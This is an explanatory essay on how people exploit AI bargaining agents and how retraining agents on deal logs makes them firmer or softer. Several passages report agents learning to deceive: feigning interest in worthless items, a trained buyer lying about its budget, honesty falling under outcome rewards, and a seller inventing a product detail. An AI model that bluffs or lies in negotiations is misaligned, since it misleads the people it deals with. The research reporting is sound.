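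The payoffs help explain why so few people took advantage of the GPT-5.2 chatbot. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both betrayed. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 37. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a player could expect about four more. Someone who betrayed the chatbot gained 7 points immediately but would lose 13 in each later round, or about 52 in total, if it retaliated for the rest of the game. The chatbot did retaliate, and it did so for longer than people did.

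So a cooperative agent is not necessarily easy to exploit. The British firm's chatbot that gave 80% off was different because the customer risked only their time by pushing it.

### What ten rounds of practice changed

Both bargaining experiments ran for ten rounds, so they offer some evidence on learning. Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that the gaps in earnings and opening offers grew or shrank over the rounds. They had also predicted that people would keep more points in two-player deals with an "AI" partner than with a "human" one. People kept 5.37 points with the "AI" and 5.26 with the "human", but on the main test this difference was too small to rule out chance.

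These results suggest that people's lower generosity is fairly stable. They provide little evidence about whether people learn to exploit machines, because the "AI" players were people and had no machine weakness to discover. People might still learn quickly to exploit an agent that, say, gives a new discount every time someone mentions a scratch.

Fu and colleagues used a real agent, which remembered nothing from one round to the next and so was the same opponent each time. First players' offers fell over the ten rounds, but at about the same rate whether they faced a person or the agent. People were probably learning that the game puts the first player in a strong position, rather than anything specific to the agent.

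People responding to offers became more willing to accept uneven ones as the rounds went on, which helped the agent. This change was stronger when the offers came from the agent than when they came from people. In the last five rounds, responders were more willing to accept an uneven offer from the agent than from a person.

Accepting made sense because players' points lost value with delay. Anyone who refused the agent's usual offer of 40 points could make a counteroffer, but their points were then worth only 40% as much, so even getting all 100 would leave them with the equivalent of 40. Refusing could punish the agent but could not earn the player more than accepting, and over time people stopped doing it.

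Players who faced the agent were also slightly more likely to report probing for the lowest amount the other side would accept. Such probing is a first step towards exploiting an agent, but earnings did not rise with experience for either side in any condition.

Fu and colleagues conclude that learning was not the main reason people treated the agent differently. This does not mean that people can't learn to exploit it. Roles changed at random, so each person made an opening offer only about five times. The agent was also not especially easy to exploit. It accepted about 83% of uneven offers, but when it refused, it turned down more points than its own counteroffer would have brought it, so someone who pushed it too far could lose a good deal.

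### Games in which people find the weakness

The evidence that people learn to exploit machines comes from older experiments, most of which used much simpler machines and many more rounds. March's *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews 90 experiments in which people played against computers. It separates two findings that others merge. People generally played more selfishly against computers, and they also often learned to exploit them, even when they initially knew little about the program or the program adapted to them.

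The clearest cases are games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock, paper, scissors, nobody can expect to win more often than they lose against an opponent who moves at random, so someone who keeps winning has probably found a pattern. *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference* (2026) reports that Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul had each person play 300 rounds against one of seven bots with fixed habits. According to *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, people readily took advantage of simple habits, such as always playing rock after paper, but struggled with more complex sequences.

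The players learned to exploit the bot's flaw by playing, without being told about it. The result also suggests that customers would find the simplest flaws in a bargaining agent first. A fixed discount in return for a threat to leave is about as simple as rock after paper. A tendency to give in only after a certain mix of offers and arguments would be much harder to spot.

People did worse when the machine was learning too. In Brockbank and Vul's *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, people played 300 rounds against bots that looked for patterns in the player's moves and used them to win. People could not outwit these bots. An agent that a company retrains every few months is closer to the fixed bots, because its habits stay the same between updates and customers have time to find them.

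But people can also exploit a machine that learns. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had people run a simulated company that competed with one run by a learning algorithm. Each chose how much to produce, and higher total production meant a lower price. People often accepted a short-term loss to steer the algorithm towards choices that suited them, which the researchers call strategic teaching.

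As a made-up example, suppose the price is $120 minus the total number of units and production costs nothing. If both companies make 40 units, the price is $40 and each earns $1,600. If the human player then makes 60 units, the price drops to $20 and the player earns only $1,200 that round. But an algorithm that always chooses the most profitable reply to its rival's last move will then cut its production to 30. The price rises to $30, and the player earns $1,800 in every round after that, while the algorithm earns $900.

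People exploited every algorithm that Duersch and colleagues tested except one that imitated. In the same example, an algorithm that copies whichever company earned more would also move to 60 units, and the price would fall to zero. The player's aggression would then cost them everything. (Copying a more successful rival has little in common with training an agent to imitate its own successful deals.)

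An agent retrained on its deal log is also a slow learning algorithm, so those who negotiate with it could in principle teach it. An individual shopper would have little reason to try, since one deal among thousands barely affects the next version. A supplier that accounts for a large share of the log has more reason, because it has more influence and may still be negotiating with the agent a year later.

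Not every experiment finds that people adapt to the machine they play against. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2002) had people repeatedly play against two kinds of learning algorithm. People's play did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithms were better than people at detecting when an opponent had become exploitable, but they responded too weakly to profit from it. March also notes that sophisticated trading programs have outperformed people in simulated markets.

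There is much less evidence from bargaining. March found only a few bargaining experiments with computer players, and they tested other things. In one, by Winter and Zamir, people took turns dividing money with a mix of humans and programs that made either low or fair offers, and people's behaviour moved towards that of the programs. In another, by Johnson and colleagues, people who had bargained with a program that played the theoretically best strategy moved closer to that strategy and kept playing that way against humans afterwards. People adapt to a machine they bargain with, but neither experiment shows them finding a flaw in it and profiting.

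### From small stakes to shopping

The amounts at stake in these cases were small. The 3.5-point difference in offers in Fu's experiment was worth 140 yen, about a dollar, and only if that round was picked for payment. George McGowan saved £70 on a mattress by haggling with Nibble. Larger sums give people more reason to look for a weakness and to keep trying after a failure. How participants are paid can also matter in this kind of game. An earlier version of *Rage against the machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2005) found some differences between online and laboratory players and traced them to differences in incentives.

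Lower generosity toward machines may matter less in a shop than in a laboratory. Fu's participants gave a human stranger about 42 points when the self-interested amount was 16, so they had room to be much less generous to a machine. Most people buying a mattress aren't trying to be generous to the seller. The lack of guilt could still carry over, though. Someone who would be embarrassed to make the same complaint to one salesperson six times may feel fine doing it to a chatbot.

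Who gets the money may also matter. Sales on Xianyu usually benefit an individual, so they are closer to Fu's condition with a human beneficiary than a large retailer's sales would be.

More realistic studies don't show people routinely getting the better of machines. Fu and colleagues describe two. In one, by Shen and Jin, consumers changed their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm than with a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were better informed. In the other, by Chen and Huang, people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. The results mostly resembled those between humans, but the models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers. Such results depend heavily on how well the agent bargains, and people could still exploit an agent that gives discount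 codes to anyone who asks.

The bigger obstacle is lack of practice. People playing rock, paper, scissors see the result of every move, hundreds of times in a row. A shopper might haggle over a mattress once in ten years and never find out how low the agent would have gone. Suppliers get more practice because the same agent may contact them whenever a contract is up for renewal. They can also automate their side, as the supplier's staff with the spreadsheet formula had begun to do. In an experiment that March singles out, Manistersky and colleagues had people write programs to bargain for them and let them revise the programs between rounds. The programs improved and came close to the theoretically best strategy.

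Shoppers can make up for a lack of practice by learning from one another. March describes experiments by Merlo, Schotter and Iyengar in which people played a bidding game 75 times against a computer, then faced a surprise round for much more money. People who watched others play could learn more than those who played themselves, and advice helped. Those who earned nothing while practising learned better than those who were paid from the start. Visitors who test a shop's bot for fun and post the results online are practising without pay, and their posts give the next customer an example to watch and advice.

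## What a deal log can teach an agent

A log full of exploited deals can make the next version a tougher or softer negotiator, depending on how developers use it. They can train the new version to copy all of the old one's replies, to copy only the replies from good deals, or to estimate what each reply was worth. All of these methods are limited because the log contains people's reactions only to what the old agent did.

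### Negotiation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions. In a negotiation, the state is the information available to the agent on its turn, such as the listing, the messages so far and the latest offer. The action is the agent's reply, including any price. The reward is a number, usually given at the end, that measures how well the negotiation went for the owner. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward on average.

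*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) sets up haggling over second-hand goods this way. The agent is the seller, and at each turn it sends a message, makes an offer, accepts or rejects. If the item sells, the reward is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price. If the talks end in a rejection, it is −20.

With these rewards, losing a sale is much worse than selling at a discount. Suppose a buyer offers $240 for the camera listed at $320. Accepting earns 7.5. Insisting on the full price earns 10 if the buyer gives in and −20 if not, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the buyer is below about 8%. If the reward were instead the gain over the seller's $200 minimum, accepting would earn 40 and a full-price sale 120, so insisting would be worthwhile if that chance were below two thirds. Depending on the reward, the same log could therefore produce an agent that gives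 in easily or a very stubborn one.

CHAI learned from CraigslistBargain, a public collection of 6,682 dialogues. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) created it for *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* by paying people to play buyers and sellers of items from real Craigslist ads. Each buyer had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the list price. Some buyers appealed to the seller's sympathy, including one who said the item was for a very sick mother. Because the buyers were playing a part, the hardship stories in the collection are probably all invented.

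### Copying the old replies

Imitation, or behavioural cloning, ignores the reward, so a reply that sold the camera for $300 counts as much in training as one that lost the sale. Developers split each logged conversation into pairs of a state s and the reply a that followed. Training then adjusts the new policy's weights to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all the pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the logged reply.

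Agents trained to imitate logged deals often give in too easily. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided up some books, hats and balls. The whole pile was worth 10 points to each person, but they valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. An agent trained to imitate these dialogues averaged 4.7 points when it bargained with people, who averaged 5.8.

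Part of the problem is that there are many more ways to make a counteroffer than to say yes, so "Deal" can be the single most probable reply even when most people would have countered.

Imitation also copies bad habits from the log. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, fine-tuned two models on about 2,000 customer-service conversations and tested them on difficult simulated customers with complaints about food orders. The smaller model gave out a voucher in 78% of conversations before fine-tuning and 42% after, while the larger model's rate rose from 38% to 45%. Both final rates exceeded the researchers' limit of 30%, and they were close together, as one would expect if the models were copying the same records.

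Small errors can also build up. One odd reply may lead to a situation that no logged conversation covers, where the next reply is more likely to be wrong too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst case. If an agent errs on a share ε of turns that resemble its training data, its expected number of mistakes over H turns can grow with H²ε. If experts could also correct it in the situations it reaches, the number would grow only with Hε. With an error rate of 1% and ten turns, the agent would make about one mistake per negotiation without those corrections and about one in every ten negotiations with them.

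### Keeping or weighting the good deals

In outcome-filtered fine-tuning, developers discard the conversations that ended badly and imitate the rest. They can also keep every conversation but give the better ones more weight. For three logged negotiations over the camera, the weights might look like this:

| Outcome | Gain over the $200 minimum | Imitation | Sales only | Gains of $50 or more | Weighted by gain |
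|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at $300 | $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Sold at $240 | $40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| No deal | $0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows how weighted training and filtering are related. Weighted training maximises the sum of r × log π(a | s), where r is the reward of the whole conversation. Filtering replaces r with 1 or 0, so it ignores the difference between a good deal and an excellent one. Weighting worked better than filtering in the paper's experiments, but the agents were learning to ask clarifying questions, not to bargain.

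Both methods give every reply in a conversation the same credit. If the agent gave a needless $15 discount and still sold the camera for $300, training reinforces the discount along with the agent's other replies. A high price may also be due more to the buyer than to the agent, since almost any seller can get a good deal from a buyer with a high limit.

A lost sale has no weight in the last three columns, so the agent learns nothing from it. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread. The average gain in the table is about $47, so the lost sale gets a negative weight and training makes the replies in it less likely. The same happens to the $240 sale, which was profitable but gained less than the average. The researchers could compare several simulated conversations that started from the same point, but a shop usually has one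 conversation with each customer, so it would have to compare customers who may have little in common.

*MindFlow+* (2025) trains an e-commerce customer service agent on replies that are each labeled with a reward. The agent learns which kinds of reply go with which label, so its developers can ask it for the kind that earned a high reward.

### Estimating what each reply is worth

Offline reinforcement learning can judge each reply separately. Many such methods estimate a value Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after giving reply a in state s and choosing the best replies from then on. The estimates have to be consistent from one turn to the next:

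Q(s, a) = r + the average, over people's possible responses, of the highest Q(s′, a′)

Here r is any immediate reward, s′ is the state after the person responds, and a′ is the agent's next reply. (In practice, a discount factor often makes later rewards count slightly less.)

Suppose a buyer has offered $240 for the camera. Accepting would gain the agent $40. In the log, 70% of buyers who got a counteroffer of $280 at this point raised their offer to $260, and the rest left. Accepting $260 gains $60, so the counteroffer is worth 0.7 × $60, or $42, which is slightly better than accepting $240. If only 60% had stayed, the counteroffer would have been worth $36, which is less than accepting.

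This calculation can combine parts of different conversations. The agent may have opened well in one and closed well in another, but never done both in the same conversation. Filtering might discard both conversations, but value estimates can still lead the new version to open like the first and close like the second.

### Replies the old agent never gave

The agent can go wrong when it compares these replies with ones that aren't in the log. Suppose the old agent never named $310 as its final price. A neural network will still estimate the value of doing so from what it learned about other replies, and nothing in the log can correct that estimate. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody took.

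Choosing the highest estimate makes the errors worse. Suppose the agent is considering 25 replies, each really worth $40, and each estimate is off by a random amount of up to $20 either way. The highest estimate will usually be above $55, and the agent will choose that reply because its error is large. The formula then passes the inflated value back to earlier turns, so replies that lead to this state also look better than they are. An agent still dealing with people would lower its estimate after trying the reply and getting a disappointing result, which an agent training only on a log can't do.

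Developers can reweight the log to estimate how a new agent would do, but only if the old agent sometimes made the choices the new one would make. If the old agent refused a certain request 10% of the time and the new one would always refuse it, developers can count each logged refusal ten times. This doesn't work if the old agent never refused the request, because the log has no refusals to count.

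Pessimistic methods treat unfamiliar replies as bad, or keep the agent from considering them. Verma and colleagues tried three versions. The simplest limits the agent to messages from a language model fine-tuned on the dialogues and prices between 70% and 100% of the previous offer. Another learns which prices people tended to offer and keeps the agent's offers close to them.

The version that did best in their tests uses conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

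log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged reply)

The sum covers all the candidate replies. If the logged counteroffer has an estimated value of 42 and the untested final price of $310 has a value of 60, the penalty is about 18. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the value of the untested price, and once the two values are equal, the penalty is below 1.

Pessimism about unfamiliar replies prevents wild gambles, but it also preserves the old agent's weaknesses. If the old agent always took $15 off when a buyer claimed to have seen the camera cheaper elsewhere, the log has no examples of it refusing. An agent retrained with a strongly pessimistic method will keep giving the discount even if refusing would earn more.

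In tests against five simulated buyers, the version of CHAI with this penalty closed 89% of deals and earned an average of 67% of the list price, counting failed deals as zero. A language model that only imitated the dialogues closed 33% and earned 21%. The other two pessimistic versions earned almost as much as the best one, but so did an older agent by He and colleagues that had practised against a simulated partner.

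Only 16 people tried CHAI. They rated it as more humanlike than the imitation model, but Verma and colleagues don't report the prices it got from them, so the study doesn't show that it bargains better with people. The researchers also point out that the reward doesn't encourage CHAI to be truthful. In one conversation, it told a buyer that it had used an iPhone for "just a month", a detail that wasn't in the ad.

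### Practising against simulated people

Developers can also use a log to build a simulated counterpart and train the agent against it. The agent can then try replies that aren't in the log, but the reactions it gets are estimates of how a real counterpart would respond.

Lewis and colleagues froze one copy of their imitation agent and trained another to win points from it over 4,086 simulated conversations. They also tested planning, in which the agent drafts ten messages before each turn, simulates five continuations for each, and sends the one with the best average result. The agent with both training and planning did very well against the frozen copy, agreeing 94% of the time and averaging 8.3 points. With people, the results were quite different:

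| Agent | Negotiations ending in agreement | Agent's points when they agreed | Agent's points overall | People's points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 77% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Imitation with planning | 72% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 57% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The toughest agent got much better deals than the imitation agent but earned slightly less overall, because more people refused to agree. It often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the simulated partner but not on people.

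These agents also learned to deceive by pretending to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then "compromising" by giving it up. In one example, an agent asked for two hats and four books, though the books were worthless to it. After the person objected, it gave up the books, kept the hats and scored 10 out of 10, while the person got 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic. People in the log were generally honest, so an imitation agent would rarely bluff, but rewarding agents for the outcome made bluffing worthwhile. Lewis and colleagues found many such cases but did not measure how common they were.

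The toughest agent sometimes wrote "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which annoyed people. This habit, too, probably came from a misleading pattern in the log. People wrote "I agree" because they had already agreed, so messages that began this way often came at the end of a dialogue and were seldom followed by more haggling. The researchers suggest that the agent therefore treated the phrase as a way to get an offer accepted.

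He et al. had the same problem with walkaways in CraigslistBargain. Their imitation agent reached agreement with people 84% of the time, but a version trained for profit did so only 22% of the time. The simulated partner tended to give in after the agent insisted for a few rounds, while real people got annoyed and left.

About 80% of the dialogues collected by Lewis and colleagues end in agreement. According to *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated person trained on them therefore tends to agree whatever the offer. In one simulated negotiation, it accepted a deal that gave it 0 points and the agent 8.

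The 80% was an accurate record of how people had treated one another, but they were mostly responding to offers from people who were also trying to reach a deal. Their responses are a poor guide to how they would respond to an agent that keeps repeating an unreasonable demand.

Chawla and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a selfish agent in the usual way, then trained a second agent against it. If the two had not agreed after 20 messages, both got zero. People failed to reach a deal in 19.8% of negotiations with the first agent, compared with 9.7% with the second. The second agent scored about the same as the first, but people's average score rose from 4.7 points to 6.2. The second agent had learned to make concessions because the selfish agent could refuse its offers.

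In *Optimal Bargaining on Ebay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Green and Plunkett simulated people from much larger commercial records. They trained neural networks to behave like buyers and sellers in eBay's "Best Offer" listings, then trained an agent to bargain with those networks. *The Science of the Deal* (2022) reports that, as a buyer, the agent opens lower than people do and bargains for longer. Both habits may be good advice for human buyers, or they may work only because the simulated sellers are more patient than real ones.

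Simulated partners have improved since then. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, training raised a buyer agent's deal rate from 61% to 75% against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not practised with. But GPT-5.4 may not walk away when a person would.

### Failed deals that the log hides

A company's own log may contain even fewer refusals than these research collections. Developers may drop failed negotiations because they look incomplete or have no final price to learn from. A simulated customer built from the remaining deals would have no examples of leaving.

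Some failed deals also look like successes in a log. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) describes haggling on Mercari, Japan's largest marketplace for second-hand goods sold between individuals. When a buyer and seller agree on a discount, the seller lowers the listed price, but the buyer isn't obliged to buy and often backs out. Anyone else can then buy the item at the lower price unless the seller raises it again.

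Suppose a seller agent lowers the price of a lamp from $50 to $40 for one buyer, who agrees and then disappears, and a stranger buys it for $40 an hour later. A log that records only agreements would contain a successful negotiation with the first buyer, and one that records only sales would contain a sale at $40. In both logs the discount seems to have closed the deal, although the stranger hadn't asked for it and might have paid $50.

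### Training on real service and sales logs

By 2025, researchers were training language models on real business conversations and deploying some of the models, though mostly for tasks other than bargaining. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) used pharmacists' conversations with patients to train an agent that asks about symptoms. At each turn, the method uses the rest of the logged conversation to identify what the pharmacist went on to find out. It rewards the agent for asking about the same things and for stopping when the pharmacist did.

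This worked much better than imitation. After training on 1,600 conversations, the smaller of two models asked a precisely targeted question 41% of the time, compared with 8% for the imitation version. The larger model, trained on over 100 times as much data, went into a live service with thousands of daily users. Its conversations led to purchases 1.87 times as often as past conversations with human staff, though other changes since then may explain some of the difference.

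The live service also includes part of the retraining loop. The team regularly picks out ambiguous or poorly handled conversations, has experts review them, adjusts the reward and retrains the agent, partly to keep up with changes in how people use the service. Wei and colleagues don't report how users responded to each new version.

Looking ahead in a log makes sense for medical questions because a patient's symptoms are the same whichever question comes first. It makes less sense for haggling. If the old agent offered $280 and the buyer came up to $260, the rest of that conversation doesn't show what the buyer would have done after an offer of $300.

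The study by Gao and colleagues is closer to bargaining because each voucher costs Meituan money. They trained a second set of models on simulated customers built from the company's records. The reward combines the customer's satisfaction with the quality of the conversation, minus a penalty λ for each voucher. The penalty rises when the agent gives vouchers in more than 30% of conversations and falls when it gives them in less than 30%.

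In the difficult test, the larger model gave vouchers in 28% of conversations, compared with 45% for imitation, and satisfaction rose from 2.2 to 3.1 out of 5, but these scores came from simulated customers. The penalty limits how many vouchers the agent gives but not who gets them, because it is the same for a customer whose dinner was ruined as for one who has learned to complain.

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) uses sales logs in a similar way. It draws its training data from 31,000 real sales dialogues and uses 10,000 more samples from live use to fine-tune a simulated customer. The results rely on a language model, rather than real customers, to judge whether the agent made the sale.

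The newest work deals with mistakes in the log. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer-support agent learns from human operators' past answers, some of which are wrong, and earns a reward only for covering claims that the system has verified. Checking a discount this way would be harder without a record of which reasons the owner accepts.

Imitation can produce a tougher negotiator than reinforcement learning does. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), imitation made agents selective about which deals to take, while reinforcement learning pushed them towards closing deals. Lewis and colleagues found the reverse. The examples an agent copies and the reward it trains for probably matter more than the choice between the two methods.

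None of these projects describes a bargaining agent that retrains on its own deals with people.

### The hardship discount

Suppose a shop's agent sells a sofa that costs the shop £700 and has a list price of £900. In one quarter, 300 buyers say they are in financial hardship, and the agent sells each of them the sofa for £800 without further questions. A competent salesperson would have asked a question or two, so buyers who made up their hardship have exploited the agent.

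Now suppose that 200 of these buyers would have paid £900 and the other 100 could not.

| | Agent grants the discount | Agent refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 buyers who could pay £900 | 200 sales at £800 | 200 sales at £900 |
| 100 buyers who could not | 100 sales at £800 | No sales |
| Total profit | £30,000 | £40,000 |

Refusing everyone earns £10,000 more. An agent that could tell the two groups apart would earn even more, with £40,000 from the first group and £10,000 from the second.

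Let e be the share of these buyers who are exploiting the agent. Granting the discount earns £100 per buyer and refusing it earns £200 × e on average, so refusing earns more when e is above one half. The threshold is the profit after the discount divided by the profit at the list price. With a £50 discount, it would be £150 / £200, or 75%, so a small discount can be worth keeping even when most of the buyers asking for it are bluffing.

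The log can't reveal e because the old agent never refused. It contains 300 conversations with a plea, a discount and a sale at £800, and the honest buyers look the same as the others. What the next version learns therefore depends on the training method:

- Imitation teaches it to grant the discount, and so does fine-tuning on every conversation that ended in a sale.
- Weighting by profit gives these sales less influence than sales at £900. But granting the discount is still the only response to a plea in the log, so the new version probably learns to grant it.
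- Subtracting the average profit can have the opposite effect. If the shop also sold 700 sofas at full price, the average profit was £170. The discounted sales were £70 below that, so training makes the discount less likely, although nothing in the log indicates that refusing would earn more. If developers compare these sales only with one another, they are all exactly average and the agent learns nothing from them.
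- Offline reinforcement learning has to guess the value of refusing. It might generalise from buyers who asked for a discount without giving a reason, didn't get one and paid £900 anyway. That would make refusing look good. A pessimistic method would distrust the guess and keep granting the discount.

The developers could end up with a soft agent or a hard one, and the share of exploiting buyers would not affect which they got, although it should. If the old agent had refused 30 randomly chosen buyers, about 20 would have paid £900 and about 10 would have left, so the log would have contained a rough estimate of e.

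Suppose the new version does refuse, and 300 similar buyers make the same plea the next quarter. (They may not, and their response affects whether repeated retraining stabilises.) Profit rises to £40,000, so the change looks like a success. The log now contains 200 sales at £900 and 100 failed deals. The failed deals were all with honest buyers who could not pay full price, but in the log they look like buyers who were bluffing and left, or who found a cheaper sofa elsewhere. If the developers again keep only the conversations that ended in a sale, the third version will learn only from the 200 buyers who pleaded hardship and then paid full price.

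## How training on deal outcomes hardens an agent

A company that fine-tunes its agent on deal outcomes usually wants a firmer bargainer. Hardening can make the agent concede less, open more aggressively or mislead more, but these changes don't always occur together.

### Measuring hardness

Suppose the seller's agent lists the camera at $320, drops to $280 and sells it for $240 to a buyer who would have paid $300. Five measures help to describe how hard it bargained:

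| Measure | How to calculate it for a seller | Camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | First price ÷ seller's limit | $320 ÷ $200 = 1.6 |
| Concession rate | Price cut ÷ gap between the previous offer and the seller's limit | $40 ÷ $120 = 33% |
| Share of the surplus | (Price − seller's limit) ÷ surplus | $40 ÷ $100 = 40% |
| Deal rate | Deals ÷ negotiations in which a deal was possible | 90 sales from 100 such buyers = 90% |
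| Honesty | A judge compares the agent's claims with its true limit | "I can't go below $250" is a lie |

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues use versions of all these measures except honesty in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. A company can calculate only some of the measures from its deal log. It knows its agent's limit, so it can track openings and concessions and check whether the agent told people the truth. Without the buyers' limits, it can't calculate the share of the surplus or tell which failed negotiations could have ended in a deal.

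An agent's average take is its share of the surplus multiplied by its deal rate, so lost deals count as zero. An agent that takes 40% of the surplus and closes 90% of its deals has an average take of 36%. One that takes 60% but closes only half of its deals averages 30%, so it earns less despite bargaining harder.

An agent can also score as hard on one measure and soft on another. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models without bargaining training. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It also conceded the fastest, giving up an average of 55% of the gap between its offer and its limit each round. A high opening can keep the price high despite such fast concessions. With a limit of $200, a seller that opened at $608 and conceded at o3's rate would drop to about $384 after one round, while one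 that opened at $400 and gave up only 43% of the gap would drop to $314. In the experiment, o3 took 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of its deals.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and took the smallest share of the surplus (24%), but it also had the lowest deal rate (86%). These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show what would happen if one model negotiated differently.

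Deception doesn't always help an agent win. In the simulated bidding of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived more when their instructions explicitly allowed it, but they didn't win more often.

### A buyer trained to pay less

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was another copy of the same model, and a program blocked any sale below the seller's cost. If the two sides reached a deal, the buyer's reward was:

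R = (buyer's budget − price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

A buyer with a $300 budget would earn a reward of 0.6 by paying $240 for a camera that cost the seller $200. A buyer who reached no deal earned 0, and one who offered more than the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. In some negotiations the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so any deal would have earned the buyer a negative reward and the best choice was to leave.

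If the buyer can get the camera for $240, holding out for $220 (a reward of 0.8) is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the deal is below 25%.

The researchers describe four phases over 60 updates to the model, each using 512 simulated negotiations:

1. **Aggressive openings (updates 0 to 12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its full budget. It soon learned to open much lower, and its reward rose.
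2. **Deadlock (12 to 20).** The openings became so low that the seller often refused to deal. The reward stalled because the many failed negotiations cancelled out a few excellent deals.
3. **Moderation (20 to 30).** The buyer opened slightly higher, and the deal rate recovered.
4. **Persuasion (30 to 60).** The openings fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at around 90%.

Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to better arguments, which they say kept the seller talking longer, but the evidence for this is thin. In negotiations where a deal was possible, conversations were longest around the deadlock and shorter by the end. The researchers also don't report testing the buyer without its messages, so the buyer may simply have learned which numbers the seller would accept.

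The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77 on products it had not seen in training. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, earned 0.40, and the same Qwen model before training earned 0.01. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both closed 92% of their deals, so the difference between their rewards came from prices. The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in its deals, and GPT-5.4 took 44%.

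In one published example, a buyer with a budget of $56 negotiated for a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The seller's cost was about $23. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and truthfully called this its maximum. After training, it opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, and two offers later the buyer got the cologne for $30, having said it could "go no higher". The study doesn't measure honesty, but in this example the trained buyer lied about its budget and the untrained one didn't. The lie was an ordinary bluff, and the seller also bluffed about its own limit.

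The example also shows that the seller conceded easily. A single absurd offer made it name a price less than half the list price. Untuned models often give in this easily, so the buyer had practised against a weak opponent.

The trained buyer did worse when GPT-5.4 played the seller, but it is unclear by how much. The paper gives 0.41 as both the average reward and the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals, with a deal rate of 75%. These figures can't both be right, because failed deals earn nothing and should pull the average reward below the share. If the reward is correct, the share was about 0.54, and if the share is correct, the reward was about 0.31. Either way, the trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4, which earned at most 0.18 in the same role.

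### Higher prices, lost deals and less honesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a smaller Qwen3 model, with 8 billion weights, and measured its honesty as well as its prices. The agents haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and salt. In each round, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

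The researchers trained the model as a buyer or seller against an untrained copy. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update.

In training, the agent knew the other side's limit, but the other side didn't know the agent's. A real shop's agent wouldn't have this large advantage, so the table also includes price changes from tests in which neither side knew the other's limit.

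| Trained agent | Price change in its favour, knowing the other's limit | Price change in its favour, neither side knowing | Change in honesty, knowing the other's limit (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 45% of the surplus | 21% | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 46% | 12% | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 35% | 48% | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 47% | 49% | −0.72 |

The trained buyers relied heavily on knowing the seller's limit, but the sellers didn't need to know the buyer's. The changes went in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000, though the researchers trained only one base model.

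The CISPO seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money. Because trades settled at the midpoint of the two sides' offers, this could happen only if the buyer offered more than its own limit. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model makes that mistake, but most people wouldn't, so they would probably refuse such prices.

Some of the simulated buyers did refuse. With the seller knowing the buyer's limit, the deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with the GRPO seller and 28 with the CISPO seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, both sellers charged much more than the untrained seller but seem to have earned less overall, by 10% and 28% of the surplus. (The paper labels these figures as averages over completed deals. But in a completed deal a higher price always means a higher gain for the seller, so the losses probably come from failed deals.)

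The two trained buyers negotiated almost identical prices and were about equally honest, but the CISPO buyer closed deals 6 percentage points more often. So agents that look equally hard on price can differ in how many deals they lose.

#### How far to trust the honesty scores

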